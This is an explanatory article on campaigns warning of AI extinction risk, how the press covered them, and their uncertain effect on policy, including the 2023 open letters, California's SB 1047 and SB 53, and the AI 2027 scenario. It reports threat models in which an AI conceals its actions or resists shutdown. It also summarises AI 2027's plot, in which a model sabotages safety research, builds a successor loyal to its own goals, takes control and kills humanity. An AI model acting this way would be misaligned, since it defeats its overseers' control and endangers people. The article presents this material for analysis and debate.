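# Public awareness and media coverage of AI existential risk, and their effect on policy

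## What awareness campaigns are trying to achieve

Since 2023 a loose movement of researchers, charities, writers and AI-company employees has tried to warn the public that advanced artificial intelligence could end human life. They are concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They use open letters, books, films, online videos, briefings for legislators and public resignations. They also write scenario reports, which are dated, step-by-step stories of one possible future, meant for others to examine and dispute. They hope that people who understand the danger will press governments and companies to reduce it. The extinction question has moved from the margins into mainstream scientific and policy debate, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*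 (2026), a study that put a survey question for AI researchers to 241 AI models.

### The argument about extinction

People who fear extinction from AI start from the trend in AI ability. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. If it does not stop, it leads to superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The next worry is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says this would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are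 in a setting that gives them the opportunity. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions might conceal what it does or resist shutdown. If it were also far more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might fail.

Sceptics dispute different steps in this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI can keep improving itself without people. He argues that existing systems improve particular components under human direction, which is far from a self-sustaining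 process. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive, but says nobody has convincingly explained how it would then come to kill every human. The investor Marc Andreessen objects to the method of the argument. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he reasons that nobody can test the extinction claim, and that it assumes a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to follow a rule blindly.

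Expert estimates do little to settle this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic whom Marcus quotes, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario report AI 2027, has given figures between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). These numbers can't be checked against past cases, so they measure how strongly informed people hold a belief, which is useful to know but weaker evidence than a percentage makes it look.

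### What campaigners ask for

Campaigners often speak of a human-friendly future, by which they mean one where people keep control of AI and decide how it is used. In that future, somebody can always correct a system or switch it off, and the decision whether to build superintelligence is not left to whichever company can do it first. Such a future could still include a great deal of AI. Campaigners mostly object to superintelligence and to the speed at which companies are approaching it.

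Campaigns differ on what public awareness should lead to. *An International Agreement* calls for all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate to halt the AI race. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, an online petition of autumn 2026, asks the United States Congress for binding safety legislation but doesn't specify its content. Some campaigns ask for no policy. The stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that researchers and company heads signed in 2023, was to make severe risks easier to talk about. Because these aims differ, it would be unfair to fault the statement for not producing a law, and odd to call the petition a success because people discussed it.

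### From a warning to a policy

A campaign that works through the public has to get through five steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. People hear the warning. This fails if news outlets give the space to other AI stories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, classified the harms in English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category.
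2. They believe it. This fails if they take the warning for marketing, or trust an expert who rejects it.
3. They rank it high. A voter can accept that AI might kill everyone and still choose a candidate on the price of food.
4. They demand something. Fear can turn into resignation instead. Klainerman describes young mathematicians who, after confident forecasts of superhuman AI, wonder whether a career in the field still makes sense. People who think an outcome is inevitable have nothing to ask for.
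5. A government or company acts. Legislators may hear the demand and decline. The Care2 petition gathered about 29,000 signatures, and its own text complains that Washington had done almost nothing and that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, did not want Congress to rush.

Campaigns lose people at each step between hearing a warning and acting on it, and these losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that half the population hears a warning, half of those people believe it, half of the believers consider it a high priority, and half of that group demand action. About 6% of the population would then make that demand. This is one reason some campaigners bypass the public and speak directly to legislators or company staff. A small group can matter a good deal if its members write laws or build AI systems.

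### Awareness, salience, agenda-setting and framing

The first three steps are awareness, belief and salience, and pollsters often confuse them. Awareness is having heard of a risk, while salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. The question "are you worried about AI?" measures something close to belief. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to compare AI with issues such as wages, crime and health care, and concern about AI can look high in the first kind of poll but much lower in the second.

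Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The classic evidence comes from the 1968 American presidential election. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, they measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and television networks covered issues such as foreign policy, law and order, and civil rights. For major news items, the correlation between the voters' emphasis and the media's was +0.967, where +1 would mean that the two rose and fell in exact proportion.

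The result is less decisive than that number makes it look. It rests on a handful of issues and compares voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that a particular person changed priorities after reading a particular paper. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlation does not prove agenda-setting, since the press and voters might both have been reacting to the same events. They thought this unlikely because few voters could follow a presidential campaign except through the news. They also checked whether voters simply absorbed what their own side was saying, and in 18 of 24 comparisons voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their preferred party or candidate.

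The rival explanation is harder to dismiss for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by the end of 2025. These users may grow more worried because of what they see at work, regardless of news coverage. So if coverage and concern rise together, that is weaker evidence of media influence than it was in Chapel Hill.

Framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, affects how people judge the issue. EBSCO's *Agenda-setting theory* treats it as nearly as important as the choice of topics. An editor can present the same new AI model as a threat to jobs, a move in a contest with China, or a step towards loss of control. American outlets already divide along political lines. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets most often covered malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets most often covered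 its social, economic and environmental costs. AI can therefore rise on the public's list of concerns without any gain for those who warn of extinction, because a voter who ranks AI first over layoffs will probably ask for help with layoffs.

### Conversation and panic

Most campaigners say they want to start a conversation, and their critics often accuse them of spreading panic. Both words could describe almost any reaction, so it helps to define them in advance. Panic here means a harmful reaction to a warning, and it has observable signs: people give up studying or saving because they expect no future, someone threatens or attacks AI staff, share prices fall sharply because of the warning itself, or a legislature passes a bill without hearings and soon has to fix it.

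In a conversation, opponents restate each other's claims and answer them, people say what evidence would change their minds, and committees call witnesses who disagree. The size of an audience shows only how many people heard. The exchange between Alexander and Pinker in autumn 2026 qualifies as a conversation, although it was angry and impolite. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that debates with an audience vote reward clever lines and reduce a complex issue to two sides, and set out his arguments in writing. Alexander then quoted the first argument in full and replied to it, though he also promised to impugn Pinker's honour later in the same letter.

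Some reactions are called panic without enough evidence. Klainerman writes of "panicked politicians" who began to discuss federal oversight after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned of extinction. He also predicts an intense, moralising movement to halt AI research. Discussing oversight is what the fifth step requires, so calling the politicians panicked needs further evidence, such as a vote without scrutiny. A peaceful movement would not be panic either, even if its demand were mistaken. His report of demoralised young mathematicians comes closer to describing panic, since it describes a harm to the people who heard the forecast.

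### Reasons to doubt the strategy

Warning that a product could destroy the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Marcus thinks that ten years of such warnings have mainly made the leading AI companies richer, because investors respond to each new one with more money. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. The worry is reasonable but hard to confirm, because investors had other reasons to invest, including products that kept improving, and it is very difficult to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products. The related distraction objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

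Campaigns also provoke opposition. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes how, after Coxon's resignation, social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign for left-wing causes or for the AI companies themselves. Johnston sees signs of an industry push behind the attacks, but concedes that many groups warning about AI are also well funded. Such opposition is to be expected. Drawing on earlier political research, Allaham and colleagues give three conditions under which an issue becomes politicised: intense coverage, resonance with the public, and polarised positions. A successful awareness campaign deliberately creates the first two. Opponents can then create the third by taking the other side, and people may start to judge the risk by party loyalty.

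The last worry is bad law. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to behave like earlier general technologies, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse. They prefer resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb shocks and recover. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, rejects the premise that AI will behave like earlier technologies. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control a system without first giving it the right goals. The disagreement over law is thus largely about the technology, since a restriction that seems reckless if AI spreads slowly may seem overdue if it spreads quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says governments face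 an "evidence dilemma", in which early action risks useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof leaves people exposed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also from the Knight Institute, discusses why governments have so far been reluctant to pay for resilience, so this moderate policy may need public pressure as much as the drastic one does.

### Whether a campaign caused a law

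Even when a law follows a warning, it is hard to show that the warning caused it. On 11 September 2026 a Reuters story, which ran as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), reported growing calls in Congress for regulation after two Anthropic researchers had spoken of extinction. That sequence does not show that the warnings caused the calls. Geo News' version, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), adds that the warnings followed incidents of AI agents "going rogue" and the departure of safety experts. Klainerman notes that OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on the day Coxon's warning appeared. Anthropic's chief executive also called for slower development. Any of these could have influenced legislators that week.

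Nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 if Coxon had stayed silent. Campaigners also tend to act when interest is already rising, so a law that was coming anyway will look like their achievement. The participants aren't neutral either, since campaigners who need donations have a reason to claim credit for a law, and opponents who want to discredit it have a reason to agree with them.

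A bill that copies a campaign's wording is better evidence of the campaign's influence than timing alone. So is a legislator naming the warning as a reason before anyone was competing for credit. If drafting began before the campaign did, the campaign cannot have prompted the bill, though it may have won votes for it. Comparing the legislature with a similar one that no campaign reached would also help. Researchers can test whether a warning changes people's beliefs or how salient the issue is to them by randomly assigning them to read it or something else, but they cannot run such an experiment on parliaments.

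The same questions therefore apply to every campaign, whatever its form:

- What did its authors want people to believe or do?
- Did the press repeat the warning, examine it or dismiss it?
- What changed in awareness, belief and salience, in polls that used comparable wording?
- Did anyone panic, or organise against the campaign?
- What did governments or companies then do differently, and what else could explain it?

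## The 2023 warnings and the laws that followed

Two warnings in the spring of 2023 brought the risk of extinction from AI into mainstream news. The first, a long open letter, made a specific demand that the AI companies ignored. The second was a single sentence that named no policy, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed it. By early November, Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety, the American president had signed an executive order on AI, and campaigners were claiming some of the credit.

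### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits, legal liability for AI harms, and public funding for safety research.

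The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories, of whom Elon Musk was the most famous, learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported on the early signatures on 29 March. By 5 May, the letter had 27,565.

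Some of the early signatures were fake. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefly appeared near the top of the list, apparently calling on his own company to stop work. The institute told Pirate Wires that his signature and Bill Gates's were false, according to *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. It said people had shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and pranksters had added names before it was ready to check them.

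Some of the researchers cited in the letter also objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter neglected existing harms. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut agreed with parts of the letter, but her own paper had argued that AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that citing a researcher for one sentence did not imply that the researcher endorsed the letter. He also said Musk had played no part in drafting it. Reuters first described Musk's foundation as the institute's primary funder, but later corrected this to a major donor.

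The institute had a reasonable answer to Mitchell's complaint about the threshold. It suggested using a model's total training computation as a stand-in for its power, and regulators later adopted that measure. But the answer was in the FAQs, and most people saw only the headline demand.

No leading lab paused. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. This claim may be self-serving, since the March 2023 FAQs describe a pause by the racing companies as the "central hope". But the FAQs also say the proposal could help build political will for measures that would take longer than six months, and the letter more plausibly succeeded in that aim.

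### Why the second warning had 22 words

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. No leader from Meta signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the fake signatures that had appeared on the pause letter.

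The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), which quotes him, adds that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Naming any policy would probably have reduced the number of signatories. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed, but Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the new 22-word statement had hardly any room for such nuance. He may have cared more that it did not ask OpenAI to do anything.

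The organisers hoped to move extinction risk into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice without seeming absurd, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the text on a forum for effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. The White House press secretary laughed that spring when a reporter asked about the fear that AI would kill everyone, according to Krueger (2023) in *Facing AI extinction*. Krueger, a machine-learning professor, also told Canada's parliament that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

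The most common objection in early online comments was that big companies wanted costly rules because smaller rivals could not afford them, a form of regulatory capture. Defenders replied that most signatories were academics with nothing to gain that way. One commenter countered that professors gain too, since worrying about extinction demands less of them than fixing harms to which they contribute. Because the statement was only one sentence long, a company head could sign it and later oppose any particular law without contradicting it.

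### How the press took it

*Time*'s cover that June carried the headline "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I glowing inside the last word, and also asked how real the risk was. TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News* collected angry replies from Twitter. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites the cover as an example of a flood of doomsday coverage but leaves out the question.

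The same issue of *Time* carried an essay by Hendrycks (2023), *Survival of the Fittest*, which was calmer in tone than the cover. He imagined a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, finds it does the job better than the staff, and then hands it the whole inbox. In his account, people give up control gradually, without any machine having to rebel, because each step looks sensible.

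Other journalists asked about the signatories' motives. In *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, Sullivan reported doubts about whether they were acting in good faith. The linguist Emily Bender made a version of the distraction objection, comparing the signatories to people who shout about a monster to hide their own practices.

The *Columbia Journalism Review* interviewed John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the American atomic-bomb project founded in 1945. The interviewer asked whether AI developers who warned about their own work were so different from those founders. Mecklin avoided judging the developers' sincerity. He thought their warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start developing ways to manage the technology. He also noted that experts disagreed about whether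 a superintelligent machine would ever exist. Judging the warnings by their effect on governments is a good approach, because a self-interested warning can still be true, and governments' conduct is easier to observe than a signatory's motives.

### Bletchley Park and the White House

In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation, and pointed to a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) added the British summit, President Biden's executive order and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. These campaigners' lists rely on the events having followed the letter. The European Commission had proposed the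 AI Act in April 2021, so the warnings cannot have prompted it, though they may have helped those who wanted stricter rules for the largest models.

The evidence that the warnings influenced policy is strongest for the summit at Bletchley Park. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced it on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech that October, he quoted the statement in full as a reason for governments to prepare for a loss of control, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He also had other reasons to act. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, Sunak wanted Britain to lead in the field, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out. At the summit, 28 countries signed a non-binding declaration that promised cooperation on safe AI.

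The summit also launched Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had funded with £100 million in April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. The taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor known partly for his essay warning about the race to "God-like AI". The essay was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared, according to Freethink. The United States announced its own institute the week of the summit.

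Seven companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House in July 2023, and Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also covered large computing clusters and watermarking, two areas where the pause letter had called for action. But many other groups had asked for similar measures, and much of the order dealt with discrimination, jobs and privacy.

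People inside government may have mattered more than the letters. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in the scholar Benjamin Buchanan to help shape AI policy. Both had come from a Georgetown think tank whose main funder worried about AI causing a catastrophe. Matheny then became head of RAND, a large policy institute. In October 2023 he told staff that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He had an interest in impressing his staff, but there was little public credit to compete for before the order came out.

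### The dispute over donor-funded staff

That funder was Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had chosen three senators to help him lead on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. A fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would bind companies now.

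A later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quoted a biosecurity researcher who called the effort "an epic infiltration". The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that the funding for AI fellows was overwhelmingly lopsided. But Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also supplied about 35% of the money for six other Senate fellows. Congress had closed its own technology office in 1995 and had few experts left, so offices accepted help from whoever offered it.

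Open Philanthropy placed its fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it takes no policy positions and refuses donors who want particular outcomes. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a post on a forum where people worry about extinction, lends him some support. It is a complaint that most of Horizon's fellows do not share the worry and that some work against it. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

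None of this removes the conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that such fellows might be serving their funders, and named Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan later responded to the same charge by saying he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

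The fellows' effect on policy remains unclear. One worked for Senator Jim Banks while his office was pressing the chipmaker Nvidia over sales to China. Banks later introduced a bill on chip exports, and his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped it.

### Lobbyists, and the demand for a specific threat

The industry hired many more lobbyists in 2023. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbying engagements on AI that year, up from 1,552 in 2022. It counts a lobbyist once for each client, so the 2023 figure covers 2,136 individuals. Many would have been hired without any talk of extinction, since AI also affects copyright, defence contracts and jobs. Much of their work was teaching members of Congress about AI. A software-industry lobbyist told ABC News, in *The AI industry uses a light lobbying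 touch to educate Congress*, that members wanted to learn and that his group met little resistance.

In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose campaign, with support from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to persuade lawmakers that AI was chiefly a business opportunity and that strict rules would help China. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that the most advanced systems frightened him. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and said that before legislating he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the task force with him, rejected licences for advanced models and said his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots".

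Lobbying does not fully explain Lieu's caution. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute screened a film on Capitol Hill about AI and nuclear war, and one of its staff urged him to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He would not commit to this, though in April he had introduced a bill to ensure that no AI could launch a nuclear weapon on its own. The bill dealt with a clear machine, act and harm, while the 22-word statement lacked such details because its organisers had left them out to win signatures.

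Campaigners had two replies. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that data on catastrophes is always scarce because they have not happened yet, and recalled that people had called his group's work on pandemics speculative before COVID. Others warned specifically that chatbots could help someone build a biological weapon. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, answered that the information in one such study was already available through Google. Berger's point justifies preparing under uncertainty, but legislators still have to decide which companies a law covers and what those companies must do. Schumer came closest to accepting the campaigners' reasoning. After hearing experts disagree, he said that with a risk so severe "we can't take the risk", and promised to look at it seriously.

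Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political fund with large donations from OpenAI's president, had $125 million for the midterm elections and was opposing Alex Bores, who co-sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. Most of the fund's advertisements did not mention AI, which suggests that its strategists did not expect the issue to win votes.

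### California's two bills

The clearest link between a warning and a law is in California. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

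OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic criticised an early draft, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He was also under pressure from a major California industry and from members of Congress in his own party. It is unclear from the veto message alone how much each reason counted.

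Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped the earlier bill's mandatory audits and shutdown requirement. The new bill was easier to comply with, since the leading companies already published such frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed it. States also remained free to regulate AI because a proposed federal ban on state AI rules failed twice in 2025, Quartz reported.

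SB 53 still put the campaigners' main idea, loss of control, into law, two years after a White House spokeswoman laughed at a question about it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident in which a model escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

### Which results lasted

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A president can issue or revoke an executive order alone, so the order was the quickest result to achieve and also the easiest to undo. The safety institutes survived under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both continued to test models. The *International AI Safety Report*,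 which the governments at Bletchley commissioned, has also continued.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the legal result that would be hardest to undo, because that would take another act of the legislature or an overriding federal law. Obernolte, who had earlier dismissed the idea of robot armies, released a draft federal framework for the most advanced models in June 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The pause the letter called for never happened, and a year after the letter Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

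## AI 2027, a scenario written to start a debate

The 22-word statement of 2023 left out how AI might kill anyone, and Ted Lieu later said he needed to know what the threat was before he could legislate. On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario report that describes such a threat in unusually specific terms. In the scenario, an American company builds superintelligence by December 2027. In the ending the authors thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

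### How the authors made it

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* is the sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast he published in August 2021. That forecast got many things wrong but anticipated American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before they answer. He had meant to continue it up to human-level AI and beyond, but "chickened out", as he put it in an introduction that Manuel, a forum user, reposted.

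He wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite their drafts. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a great deal to its success by making it engaging. Alexander described the team himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

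Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. For the period up to 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game in which players act as governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. Trends were less useful as a guide after 2026, because in the story AI starts to speed up AI research. The team thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times faster or slower than they described.

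### The plot and its two endings

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without that help. China's government gathers the country's best researchers around a single company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of OpenBrain's latest model. The theft puts China only months behind. Each new OpenBrain model then helps build a better one, and the process accelerates until the company has superintelligence at the end of 2027.

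Meanwhile the models become misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with what their developers intended. OpenBrain's staff find signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. The company carries on, so an employee quits and leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to vote on whether to slow down, and everything after October 2027 depends on how it responds to this public warning.

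In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. Governments and companies give the new system more and more authority because it is capable, and robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China agree to hand over control to a joint AI, unaware that the systems on both sides are misaligned. By 2030 the AI no longer needs human workers, and it releases a biological weapon.

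In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few extra months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. Lifland conceded that even this ending may not be good, since it could give a few people a great deal of power.

The authors wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a more robust happy ending, in which humanity had plenty of time to solve the problem, but Lifland said they could not make the international politics believable. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, found a weak point in the published slowdown ending, asking why Agent-4 would let people catch it when it could probably see the investigation coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He answered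 in part that an AI able to outwit the committee would bring about the race ending anyway. That is a reasonable defence of the report as a whole, but it makes the slowdown ending seem more dependent on luck.

### What a dated story can do

AI 2027 said that it aimed for predictive accuracy and was not recommending anything. It asked readers to "debate and counter" the scenario, expressed hope for "a broad conversation about where we're headed", and promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Lifland complained that people in earlier discussions had spoken of an AI takeover without working out how it would happen.

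A writer who has to fill in each month has to be specific. "Loss of control" on a list of risks gives a reader little to dispute, but a computer security expert can argue in detail about whether Chinese spies could copy a multi-terabyte file from a guarded server in February 2027. The events also have to fit together. If the theft fails, China is further behind and the committee is under less pressure. Because the events have dates, anyone can check them later. The form also holds people's attention. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader who went back to test the report's predictions six months after its release wrote that it was the first thing that "viscerally conveyed" how urgent the danger might be.

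The details that make a story convincing also make it less likely to be true. If a story makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. But people tend to judge a more detailed story as more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

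Lifland acknowledged that some details in *AI 2027* were improbable. He recalled that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI having the particular goals it has in the story. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, since keeping them alive would take few resources, though many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the report. Someone who had read only the race ending would not guess that the team was this uncertain. He also thought that the team had probably included too few surprises. An author who always picks the most likely next event writes a story in which nothing unlikely happens, so events unfold more smoothly than they would in reality.

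### Who read it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* counted almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks, and 166,000 viewers of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *The New York Times* covered the report in print and on its podcast *Hard Fork*. Kokotajlo also appeared with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and members of the team spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario while noting that nobody can know the future. Other experts were unimpressed. Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it lacked a scientific basis. In July 2025 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, released a video version. It drew more than five million views, so it probably reached many more people than the report did.

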